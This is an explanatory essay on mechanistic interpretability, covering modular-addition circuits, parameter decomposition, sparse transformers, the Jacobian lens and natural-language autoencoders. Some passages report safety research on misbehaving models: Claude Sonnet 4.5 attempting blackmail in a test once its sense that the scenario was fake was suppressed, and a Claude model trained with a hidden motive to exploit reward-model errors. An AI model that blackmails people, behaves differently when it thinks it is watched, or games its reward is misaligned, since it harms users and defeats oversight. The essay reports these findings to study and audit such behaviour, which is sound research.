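*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives one of the most complete accounts so far of a network's computation, for a very small network. The network, a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, was trained to add two numbers modulo 113, which means keeping the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For example, 60 + 70 = 130, which leaves a remainder of 17. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised them, but it got nearly all the other pairs right only after about 10,000 passes through the data.

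The network's algorithm treats numbers as positions on a clock face. On a clock with 113 hours, 60 is at 191.2° and 70 is at 223.0°. The two angles add up to 414.2°, which is a full turn plus 54.2°, the position of 17. The network does this with cosines and sines, where w = 2πk/113 and k is the number of times the clock hand goes round between 0 and 113. For k = 1 the steps are:

1. The embedding, which turns tokens into vectors, represents each number by the cosine and sine of its angle. For 60 these are (−0.981, −0.193), and for 70 they are (−0.731, −0.682).
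2. The attention and MLP layers combine them using two trigonometric identities, and get (0.586, 0.811), the cosine and sine of 54.2°.

   cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

   sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

3. The output weights give every candidate answer c the score cos(w(a+b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b)) sin(wc), which equals cos(w(a+b−c)). This is 1 when c is 17 and less for every other answer.

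With k = 1, however, the answer 18 scores 0.9985, only 0.0015 below the correct answer, so a tiny error could change the result. Every other single frequency has a near tie at least as close. For k = 14, the answers 9 and 25 score 0.9985. Since the near ties involve different answers at different frequencies, the network can separate the answers by adding several waves together. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used five.

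| Frequency k | Score of 17 | Score of 18 | Score of 33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.37 | 0.96 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.65 | 0.34 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.94 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.97 | −0.65 |
| Sum (before rounding) | 5 | −1.97 | 2.59 |

If the five waves have equal weight, the highest-scoring wrong answers are 33 and 1, each 2.41 below the correct answer.

Nanda and colleagues checked this account against the weights and activations as well as the outputs. The weights from the neurons to the output consist almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency, and the remainder is less than 0.55% of their size. The sum of cosines explains 95% of the variation in the scores. Removing the ten directions from the neurons' activations raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 expected from guessing. Removing all the other frequencies from the scores lowered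 the loss by 70%. The account is imperfect because 79 of the 512 neurons do not closely follow a single frequency.

Nanda and colleagues also measured how well earlier versions of the network did with only the five frequencies, and found that the algorithm had formed gradually, well before accuracy on new pairs jumped. Nobody designed the algorithm, so this is good evidence that ordinary training can produce a computation that people can write down. But the network does only one task, and that task has a short mathematical solution.

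### The same circle with a different algorithm

Similar networks can solve the same problem in different ways. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small networks to add modulo 59. Some used the clock algorithm, but others used a method the researchers named the pizza. It also places the numbers on a circle, then takes the midpoint of the two inputs. The line from the centre through this midpoint depends only on the sum, so the network can find the answer from the slice of the circle that contains the midpoint.

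The pizza algorithm has a characteristic weakness. On an ordinary clock, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre. So is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the first sum is 8 and the second is 10. The score for answer c reflects this:

score = |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

The first factor is close to zero when the inputs are nearly opposite, so the network needs several circles that fail on different pairs. A pizza network got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three.

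This factor also distinguishes the algorithms, because in a clock network the correct answer's score should not depend on the difference between the inputs. For each of three circles in a pizza network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores and the clock formula about 75%. Modest changes to a network's width or the strength of its attention could switch it from one algorithm to the other. Some networks ran several imperfect pizzas in parallel, and others did not use circles.

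Both kinds of network arrange their representations of numbers in circles but use different algorithms, so a researcher who looked only at the representations might have concluded that they work the same way. The XOR network had thousands of explanations, but here the networks themselves differ, and an experiment can show which algorithm each one uses. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) looks for a more abstract algorithm that the variants share.

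Multiplication modulo a prime seemed harder to understand, because networks that learned it appeared to use every frequency at once. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the wrong choice of coordinates. Every non-zero number modulo a prime is a power of one suitable base, so numbers can be multiplied by adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 = 3² and 6 = 3³, so 2 × 6 = 3⁵ = 5. When the researchers arranged the numbers by exponent, they found that the network used only a few frequencies and was adding the exponents on a clock.

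### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

Running the addition network on all 12,769 pairs proves how accurate it is, but this takes no understanding, and it quickly becomes impractical as the number of possible inputs grows. A model that takes four whole numbers between 0 and 63 has about 16.8 million possible inputs, and a language model has far too many to try. A shorter proof has to use something about how the network works.

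In 2024, Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues turned this into a way to measure understanding. They trained small transformers from 151 random starting points to pick the largest number in a list, and devised 102 computer-assisted strategies for proving a minimum accuracy. If someone knows that the model attends mainly to the largest number, a proof can check how strongly the model prefers one number to another across 4,096 pairs, instead of checking 16.8 million lists. They found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and that a more faithful understanding led to tighter guarantees.

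This measure is harder to satisfy by accident than a test on examples, because a proof covers every input. But small errors can add up and make the proof fail. Suppose the right answer leads by 1, and an explanation ignores 20 terms that can each change the lead by up to 0.1. The terms mostly cancel in practice, but unless the explanation shows why, the proof has to allow for all 20 reducing the lead, by a total of 2, and so cannot guarantee the right answer. Gross and colleagues identified this build-up of errors as a key obstacle. The method shows what complete understanding of a small model would allow, but nobody has a comparable proof for a large language model.

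### What counts as a circuit

For larger networks, researchers usually aim for a circuit instead of a complete algorithm. A circuit is drawn as a graph, with the network's parts as nodes and their connections as edges. Its size and meaning depend on several choices.

One choice in writing down a computation is how large its parts should be. In 2022, researchers traced how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". According to *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a post by a researcher who worked on OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, the 2022 circuit contained more than two dozen whole attention heads, each with 64 channels, and did not cover the MLPs. Each head in an attention layer separately selects which tokens to read from. If the parts can be that complicated, someone can have the whole circuit and still not know what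 each part does.

Researchers also have to choose what to do with the parts of the network outside the circuit. They often set those parts to their average activation, and the result depends on which texts they average over. An average over sentences about people giving things to one another still contains the information that the input is such a sentence. An average over ordinary training text lacks that information, so it is a stricter test.

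A circuit that works for one prompt may not work for a similar one. Proposing a circuit therefore means claiming that certain parts of the network are enough to produce a behaviour on certain inputs when the rest of the network is in a certain condition. Two circuits for the same behaviour may differ only because the researchers who found them made different choices.

### Tracing a single answer

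In 2025, Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced circuits in a production model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, using attribution graphs. They trained transcoders whose units could write to several later layers. For each prompt, they held fixed how much each token attended to every other token, and included the transcoders' errors as extra nodes in the graph. With attention fixed, one unit's direct effect on another is still its strength times a constant, even when the two units are at different tokens. If a unit for Dallas has a strength of 4 and the constant is 0.5, it adds 2 to the input of a unit for Texas. The graph shows the largest of these effects between the prompt and the answer.

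When the prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed units for Texas between the units for Dallas and those for Austin. Replacing the Texas units' activity with that of units for California made the model answer Sacramento. Arora and colleagues later found a similar intermediate step in neuron circuits for the same kind of question. In another example, units for a possible rhyming word were active before the model began to write the line that would end with that word.

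These findings come from an ordinary trained model, and the interventions are fairly strong evidence that the steps are real. But the graphs leave a lot out. Because the researchers fixed the attention pattern, a graph can show that information moved from one token to another but not why the model attended there. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) adds that the connections between units are too noisy to read without a particular prompt, and that later work explaining attention still did not usually give simple circuits. The Anthropic team reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

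An attribution graph also differs from an algorithm. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues point out in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) that nobody can calculate the model's output from the graph alone. An edge records how much one unit influenced another on one input, but not the rule that relates them on other inputs. The clock formula gives the scores for any two numbers.

### Splitting the weights

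Parameter decomposition splits a network's original weights into parts that add up to them, without using a second network such as a transcoder. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the first version, which needed a lot of memory because each part was as large as the entire network. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) replaced it with a less computationally demanding method, which Bushnaq and colleagues extended to a small language model.

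Their method divides each weight matrix into pieces that read a single direction and write a single direction. Suppose a matrix has the rows (3, 1) and (1, 3). It is the sum of two such pieces:

- Piece A has the rows (2, 2) and (2, 2), and responds to inputs along (1, 1).
- Piece B has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and responds to inputs along (1, −1).

For the input (1, 1), piece A outputs (4, 4) and piece B outputs nothing, so removing B would change nothing. For (1, −1), only B matters. Splitting the matrix into its two rows instead would give two pieces that both matter for both inputs. If these are the inputs the network usually receives, A and B are the better division, even though every entry of the original matrix is non-zero.

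The method searches for divisions like this one. The pieces have to add up to the original weights, and each input should need as few of them as possible. Each piece should also be simple, and removing any combination of the unneeded pieces, wholly or partly, should leave the output almost unchanged. A helper network estimates how much each piece matters for each token, and training minimises a weighted sum:

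loss = β₁ × (error under the most damaging removals)
 + β₂ × (error under random removals)
 + β₃ × (number of pieces needed)
 + β₄ × (extra penalty on pieces that are needed often)
 + β₅ × (weights that the pieces leave out)

An optimiser finds the most damaging removals by adjusting how much of each unneeded piece to remove until the output is as bad as possible. Requiring the output to survive these removals rules out a decomposition with one special piece for each training example. Such a decomposition could reproduce the network's answers perfectly without describing anything inside it, but it fails because the pieces for other examples may be left on, and they would ruin the answer.

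Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They allowed 38,912 pieces, but the method used only about 10,000, of which an average of 205 mattered for each token. When they varied the number of pieces allowed, the number in regular use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas transcoders used more units whenever more were available. This suggests that, unlike sparse autoencoders, the method does not split features without limit. The method also found two pieces that together make the model attend to recent tokens. These were spread over several attention heads, so studying one head at a time would have missed part of the mechanism.

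The decomposition's accuracy is more modest. The original model had a loss of 2.71. With only the important pieces, the loss was between 2.94 and 3.02, about what the model had reached after 8–12% of its training. Bushnaq and colleagues also edited one piece so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face. The edit worked, but an ordinary fine-tuning method with 947 examples did better and had fewer side effects. The researchers had chosen the task because it seemed to involve few pieces.

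Researchers can most easily check whether the pieces are a network's real mechanisms in toy networks whose mechanisms they already know. Some mechanisms consist of several pieces, so Mayner's *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms* compares ways of grouping them. Grouping pieces that tend to matter at the same time matched the known mechanisms with a score of 0.99, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. On a separate artificial benchmark, the same approach did no better than chance. The 67-million-parameter model has no known mechanisms to compare against.

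### Six pieces or 150

Bushnaq and colleagues used the decomposition to study a problem that affects circuits generally. After "The princess lost", their model gave "her" a probability of 0.586. They searched for the smallest set of pieces that could make this prediction without the others, and found six. Four carried the information that a princess is female from "princess" to "lost", and the other two responded to the verb and made a pronoun more likely. With only these six pieces, the probability of "her" rose to 0.895.

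The six-piece circuit is easy to read and even works for "The lady lost", but it is incomplete. When an optimiser chose which of the supposedly irrelevant pieces to keep, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. The six pieces can promote "her" but cannot suppress other parts of the network that promote different words. A circuit that mostly withstood this test, giving "her" a probability of 0.443, needed 150 pieces, and the researchers interpreted only the main paths through it.

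A second example shows how switching off everything outside a circuit can mislead. The model had to close an angle bracket, and gave the correct symbol a probability of 0.547. Removing the relevant attention pieces from one layer of the full model reduced this to 0.015, so the model relied on them. But when the researchers removed the same pieces from the circuit with everything outside it also switched off, the probability stayed close to 1, so that test would have classed the pieces as unnecessary.

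Bushnaq and colleagues suspect this problem affects much of the literature on circuits, which rarely uses adversarial tests. That seems plausible, but it is unclear how strict the test should be. Features in superposition overlap slightly, and an optimiser can combine many harmless overlaps into a large error that would never occur in practice. Their own decomposition withstands about 20 steps of this optimisation but fails badly after 160. They suggest requiring robustness only to removals someone might want to make. This is sensible, but it makes a circuit's size depend partly on its intended use.

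This is the best evidence so far that the weights of an ordinary language model can be divided into mostly readable parts. The researchers have not yet written down the computation, because they have not worked out how the parts interact in the network's nonlinear steps, and they trace the connections with attribution graphs, which have the limits described above. In a May 2026 post with the same title, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the team called the approach "more-or-less ready" for use at scale on models people care about. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) describes a method that uses less compute and looks only for the mechanisms a model uses on chosen data.

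### Networks built to have readable circuits

Researchers can also train a network so that its computation is easier to read. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models only about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero, so each neuron had few connections. For each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it. To test a circuit, they held each activation outside the circuit at its average over ordinary training text.

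The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss. The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double quotation mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string, where that value determines the closing mark. The researchers spent about a day on each of the three circuits they interpreted by hand.

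Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It marks each opening bracket, averages the marks over all the preceding tokens, and checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. The researchers used this description to find inputs that fool the model. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 100 tokens they give only 0.02, so the model should fail on long nested lists, and it did. An unmatched bracket in a comment also made it treat a simple list as nested. These failures are more convincing evidence than the circuit's small size because they occurred in the complete model, so they do not depend on how the researchers switched off the rest of the network. Long nested lists also fooled ordinary models of similar ability, which suggests that those models use a similar method.

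But the sparse models that yield readable circuits need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues struggled to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights without losing interpretability, and they think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. Making a model larger while keeping the number of non-zero weights constant improved both its ability and its interpretability, but some nodes in the more complicated circuits still had several functions.

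A readable computation in a sparse model shows that one can exist for a task, but an ordinary model may do the task differently. The researchers therefore trained a sparse model together with an ordinary one and added "bridges" that translate the activations of each into those of the other. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar experiment on a different task had a weaker effect. These results are promising, but the bridges are themselves trained, and two tasks are not enough to show that the models compute in the same way.

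Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, later asked whether people can understand single weights without choosing a task first. They removed one weight at a time and noted where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight matters. For instance, one weight mattered around words like "called" and "shouted". A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else undid at most 25%. The rule also had to cover no more than half of the text and work reliably on new text.

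| Model | Type | Non-zero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's code model | weight-sparse | 15% |
| Story model | weight-sparse | 9.6% |
| Story model | ordinary | 1.5% |
| Pythia 70M | ordinary | 0.4% |

The two story models provide the fairest comparison, because they have the same architecture and differ in whether training forced most weights to zero. The comparison shows that sparsity makes single weights much easier to understand. But even in the best model, about 85% of the non-zero weights had no reliable short rule. A rule also describes when a weight matters, not what it contributes, so even a complete set of rules would not be an algorithm.

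### How far a complete account could go

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues for still pursuing complete understanding. The author compares this to finding a program's faults with a debugger instead of guessing at them from its printed output, and hopes that researchers could build a fully interpretable model as capable as GPT-1, the first model in OpenAI's GPT series, and learn from it how to interpret larger ones. The author admits that every existing method currently scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise, so the field has to measure its progress with weaker tests.

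A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* objected that a person cannot hold all the detail of a large model in mind. Looking up only the relevant part does not fully solve this, because the person must also show that nothing elsewhere in the model changes the answer. The princess example supports the objection, since the six pieces that seemed relevant gave a wrong explanation of a small model's choice of one word. A computer could do much of the checking, as in the compact proofs, but small unexplained effects added up quickly in those proofs.

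## Can a network's internal state be translated into plain language?

Someone has to work out what each part of a circuit or dictionary of units means, and the labels are sometimes wrong. The unit labelled "coffee", for example, fired on "coffin". Other methods translate an activation directly into words. The words are easier to use, but some of their content may come from the translator instead of the activation.

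### The logit lens

Every language model already contains a translator from vectors to words. After the last layer, the model rescales the residual stream vector, a step called normalisation, and multiplies it by a matrix W_U that has one row per token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the resulting scores into probabilities for the next token. The logit lens, which dates from a 2020 blog post, applies the same steps to the vector h from an earlier layer:

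logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

The result is the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing. *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article, applies this to Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with 34 layers, using the text "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The lower layers give vague continuations such as "been" and "not". "Spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26, and "eight" appears at layer 29.

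The logit lens assumes that every layer represents a given concept along the same direction. This is roughly true of the last few layers, but earlier layers can use different directions, so reading them with the final matrix often gives gibberish.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, corrects for this by estimating how a change in an early vector would affect the final one. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced it at Anthropic. A Jacobian is a table of how much each entry of one vector changes when somebody slightly changes each entry of another. The researchers computed it between the vector at token t and the final vectors at t and all later tokens t′, then averaged over 1,000 ordinary texts:

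J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), for t′ ≥ t

J-lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J h))

If J leaves every vector unchanged, the J-lens is the same as the logit lens. For a small example, suppose that vectors have two entries and the vocabulary has only two words, "legs" and "spider", whose rows of W_U are (1, 0) and (0, 1). A middle layer holds h = (2, 0). Leaving out the normalisation, the logit lens gives "legs" a score of 2 and "spider" a score of 0. Now suppose that, on average, the later layers swap the two entries. Then J h = (0, 2), and the J-lens gives "spider" a probability of about 88%.

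Averaging over texts matters because a Jacobian from a single text would mix a vector's general effect on what the model tends to say with effects specific to that text. Including later tokens matters because a model often represents a concept well before it uses the word, or without ever using it.

In the Gemma test, the J-lens gives "spiders" from layer 21, several layers before the logit lens does. An older method, the tuned lens, fits a separate correction for each layer by training it to predict the model's final output, which makes it skip to the answer. For one question with the answer "red", Gurnee and colleagues found that the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red", while the tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the model. The J-lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token, which is reasonable because it is meant to show intermediate steps.

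### Replacing the spider with an ant

To test whether the model uses these words, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The J-lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Each word's direction is its row of W_U J. The researchers measured the activation along the directions for "spider" and "ant", exchanged the two amounts, and left the rest unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

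Across 50 such two-step questions, the swap produced the intended answer in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the animals took effect about 17 percent earlier in the network than swapping the answers directly, which suggests that the "ant" direction doesn't simply contain some "6". If it did, both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

A single swap can also change the answers to several questions. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. In 192 such trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 swaps worked, or 101 at double strength. At normal strength, country swaps worked in 42 of 48 trials and number swaps in none. Either the model does not use the directions the lens finds for this kind of number task, or it represents small numbers in some other way.

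These swaps are better evidence than the ones that found a false carry in Llama, where the map was trained to fit the carry labels. The J-lens is fixed in advance from ordinary text, so it cannot adapt to the algorithm being tested. The J-lens also passes the removal test. Removing the ten strongest J-lens directions at each token over a wide band of layers reduced accuracy on the two-step questions to near zero, but almost no accuracy was lost on multiple-choice questions and sentiment classification. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its working, presumably because it no longer had to hold the intermediate results internally.

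### The part the lens can read

Gurnee and colleagues then measured how much of an activation the J-lens vectors account for. There are more vectors than dimensions, as in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, so they allowed only about 25 vectors in each sum, because that was typically how many improved the fit more than random directions did. They call the set of vectors that these sums can form the J-space.

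The J-space part never explained more than 10% of the variance in activations beyond what random directions explained. *J-Space* notes that this does not mean it takes up 10% of the dimensions or holds 10% of the information. Variance measures how much the activations vary, and small variations can matter a lot.

For 90 two-step questions, the researchers built a direction for the hidden intermediate concept without using the J-lens, then split it into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part held roughly 10–15% of the direction's variance, but swapping it changed the answer to the intended one in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when the researchers also held the J-space part at its original value.

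Other tasks do not use the readable part of the network's internal state. After reading a Spanish passage, the model could name a famous author in that language, and swapping "Spanish" for "French" in the readable part changed its answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. The same swap did not affect its ability to continue the passage in Spanish. In another test, the model wrapped lines of text at the right width, which requires tracking their length, but no numbers appeared in the J-lens. When the researchers asked for the length, numbers appeared, and swapping them changed the answer from 46 to 65.

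A concept can affect what the model does without appearing in the lens, and a concept that appears may play no part in the task. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens might not show a harmful behaviour that has become automatic.

The lens also has only one direction per token, so it shows "photosynthesis" only as "phot" and "blackmail" as "black". A variant called the template lens builds a direction for a given word by averaging the activations just before it in passages that lead up to it. Using these directions to replace Tchaikovsky with Beethoven changed the model's answer for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. But someone has to choose the vocabulary in advance, and the template lens sometimes skips to the answer, as the tuned lens does. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) scores longer candidate phrases against an activation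 and checks whether the ranking changes when a different activation is used.

Even a list of words drawn from a perfect vocabulary shows little about how the words relate. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could come from a question about spiders or from a remark that a spider had lost one of its eight legs. If models bind concepts to roles, as McCoy and colleagues argue, the J-lens does not show which concept fills which role.

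### Replications and outside reviews

Neuronpedia offers J-lenses for 36 open models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, and reproduced the spider reading on a Qwen model. It found that swaps easily overshot on smaller models, so users had to apply them to fewer layers. A separate replication on Qwen 3.6 27B produced broadly similar results using only 25 texts to compute J.

A test on two sizes of GPT-2 was less favourable to the J-lens. The logit lens predicted the next token better in every layer of the small model and in 22 of 23 layers of the medium one. Next-token prediction is partly the wrong test, since the J-lens is poor at it in Claude too. But the J-lens also did worse at predicting later tokens, which is harder to explain because its definition includes effects on those tokens. GPT-2 may be too small to have much of a J-space, or the logit lens may suit GPT-2 unusually well.

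One of the original experiments also has a plausible alternative explanation. In a safety test that gives the model an opportunity to blackmail an executive, the J-lens showed "fake" and "fictional" while Sonnet 4.5 read the scenario. Sonnet attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, but in 13 after the researchers removed the directions for such words. The share of runs in which it wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%. Representing the scenario as fake probably did make Sonnet less likely to attempt blackmail. But the same directions also make the model more likely to write "fake", so removing them may have worked partly by keeping that idea out of its written reasoning.

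The comparison with a "global workspace" comes from a theory of the brain in which selected information becomes available to many processes at once. Anthropic invited the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, to respond for *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. According to *J-Space*, they saw strong evidence of this kind of availability, but stressed that the J-space consists of directions in shared units and not of dedicated neurons. Reading activations as words does not depend on the comparison.

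### Asking a second model

Researchers can also get around the limits of single words by training a language model to describe activations in sentences. An activation oracle, a term Karvonen and colleagues introduced in 2025, answers questions about an activation, such as "What language is this text in?" Researchers train it on activations from conversations in which an earlier instruction determines the answer. For example, if a user asks an assistant to construct a paradox about quantum mechanics, the oracle learns to answer questions about the topic from the activations alone. It answers better if it first trains on a simpler task, such as reproducing the text that led up to an activation. Researchers evaluate an oracle by asking it questions whose answers they already know.

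The wording of a question can influence an oracle's answer, which is a weakness of the method. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained oracles for Claude Opus 4.6 and found that simple changes of wording moved the scores by about 10% in either direction. When they asked one why a model gave a particular answer about bypassing electronic locks, it made up an explanation about memorable brand names. They acknowledge that their narrow training data probably made both problems worse.

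### Describing an activation well enough to rebuild it

A natural-language autoencoder, or NLA, needs no questions or answers. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but its middle layer is a passage of text. One language model, the verbalizer, receives an activation h in place of a word and writes a description z. A second, the reconstructor, sees only the text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises

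loss = average of ‖h − reconstructor(z)‖²

The reconstructor learns to reduce this error through ordinary training. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning. It writes several descriptions, and training makes those that led to better reconstructions more likely.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started both models as copies of the one under study, but this alone led to nonsense. They therefore first trained the pair on summaries of the text before each activation, after which the pair explained 30–40% of the variance in the activations. Reinforcement learning raised this to 60–80%. Explaining 70% of the variance means that the squared error is 30% of what one would get by always guessing the average activation.

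The best argument for NLAs is that they have helped researchers find things they were not looking for. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The NLA descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker well before it replied. This led the researchers to training examples whose prompts had been translated into English but whose answers remained in the original language.

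The researchers also steered the model by editing descriptions. When Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", they changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, the carrots to cheese and "habit" to "house". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to the activation. About half the time the model then finished the line with "mouse" or "house", although some of the lines were strange. In another test, changing "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description made the model more likely to give the odd number a user had asked for, even though its instructions rewarded even numbers. Adding a random vector had less effect. The second test is more convincing because the edit did not mention the answer.

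### Descriptions that are false but work

NLAs also produce false claims. Given a text about Korean historical records, an NLA's output included a king and a source that were not in the text. Claims about the general theme were correct more often than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more often true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as training improved the reconstruction.

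The training objective explains why. Suppose the verbalizer writes "King Jungjong" whenever a text concerns Korean royal records, whether or not he appears in it. The reconstructor can learn that the name stands for such records and rebuild the activation well, so the verbalizer is rewarded even when the claim is false. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) concludes more generally that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation while being wrong about it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites results from a similar system by Chalnev. Its descriptions picked the right activation out of 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, yet simple linear probes were better than the descriptions at classifying the same activations.

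Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ruled out the possibility that the descriptions were a secret code between the two models. Paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points or translating them into French reduced the reconstruction quality only slightly, so most of the information lies in the ordinary meaning of the words. These tests can't detect false claims, however, because a false claim is still false when paraphrased. Deleting true claims hurt the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

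A description can also come from the verbalizer's own knowledge rather than from the activation. The researchers tested NLAs on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had deliberately trained to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers. Its training included documents about an invented Oxford study of those errors. AI agents with an NLA could find this hidden motive without access to the training data, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. But the verbalizer began as a copy of the altered model, so it had also been trained on the documents about the invented study. It may have recognised a chocolate recipe as an example of one of the study's errors and added the rest from memory. The discovery is useful for an audit either way, but it is much weaker evidence about what the activation contained.

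Checking an NLA's explanations against another method helps show whether the verbalizer invented them. Gurnee and colleagues compared the NLA with the J-lens at about 800 points in transcripts of Opus 4.6, looking for signs that the model suspected a test. In comparisons between a point the NLA had flagged and one it had not, the J-lens score was higher at the flagged point about 85% of the time. The J-lens does not use a second language model, so invention by the verbalizer is unlikely to explain all of this agreement.

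Other researchers are trying to change the objective. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, point out that two descriptions can earn the same reward while fitting different activations. For example, one description might fit the values −1 and 1 equally often, while another fits 0 three-quarters of the time and −2 and 2 an eighth of the time each. For both, the best single guess is 0, with an average squared error of 1. Their method bases the reward on the whole range of activations a description fits, which slowed the growth of false claims in three families of open models. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, also reduced false claims, and separately extended NLAs to use activations from several layers and tokens. They found that long training can make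 an NLA worse at some of their auditing tests, so descriptions that allow better reconstruction are not always more useful.

The method may not work as well on smaller models. An NLA that Neuronpedia hosts for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters worked for simple concepts, but the site's team could not reproduce the planned rhymes.

### How much of the state the words cover

Gurnee and colleagues also built a method between the two, the oracle lens. They train a model to propose short phrases for an activation, but fix in advance the vector each phrase stands for, which prevents the method's two halves from jointly learning a false description. On activations near the incriminating email in the blackmail scenario, the lens produced "personal leverage over him".

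| Method | Output | Share of variance explained | What training can adjust |
|---|---|---|---|
| J-lens | about 25 single words | at most 10% more than random directions | nothing, since J comes from the model itself |
| Oracle lens | a few short phrases | 31% | the choice of phrases |
| NLA | several paragraphs | 60–80% | the text and its translation back into a vector |

The percentages come from different models and use different measures. The 31%, for instance, counts variation in every direction equally. Even so, the methods that explain more also have more freedom to fit the activations, so the NLA's 60–80% cannot be the share of the state that people understand. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) adjusts reconstruction scores so that a match with the wrong activation counts as zero, but measures faithfulness one claim at a time. An NLA with an excellent score could still produce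 many false claims.

The J-lens figure is better evidence that readable representations exist, because it involves the least fitting and the swaps show that the model uses what the lens reads. It also measures how much the lens leaves out, though some of the remainder may be readable in another way. Outside the J-space, Gurnee and colleagues found sparse autoencoder units for the loop variable in a program that counts down and for the first digit of a page range in a citation. A person can understand both, but neither has a one-word name. Nobody has measured how much of the other 90% is like this.

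## What if the network uses concepts that people do not have?

The J-lens misses some concepts that have no one-word name but that a person can understand after a sentence of explanation. A harder case would be a concept that the network represents clearly, perhaps with a direction of its own, but that matches nothing people have thought of. Olah expected concepts like this in systems beyond human level. Chess programs are a good place to look for them, because they have played far better than people for decades, and centuries of records document what human players know.

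### Human concepts in a self-taught chess program

AlphaZero, a DeepMind system, learned chess only by playing against itself. Its neural network takes a position, suggests moves and estimates the result. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) tested whether the network contains the concepts that human players use. They wrote each concept as a function that gives a number for any position. Some were simple, such as whether a player still has both bishops. Others, such as king safety, came from the code of Stockfish, a conventional chess program. They trained linear probes to predict these numbers from each layer's activations, at many stages of AlphaZero's training.

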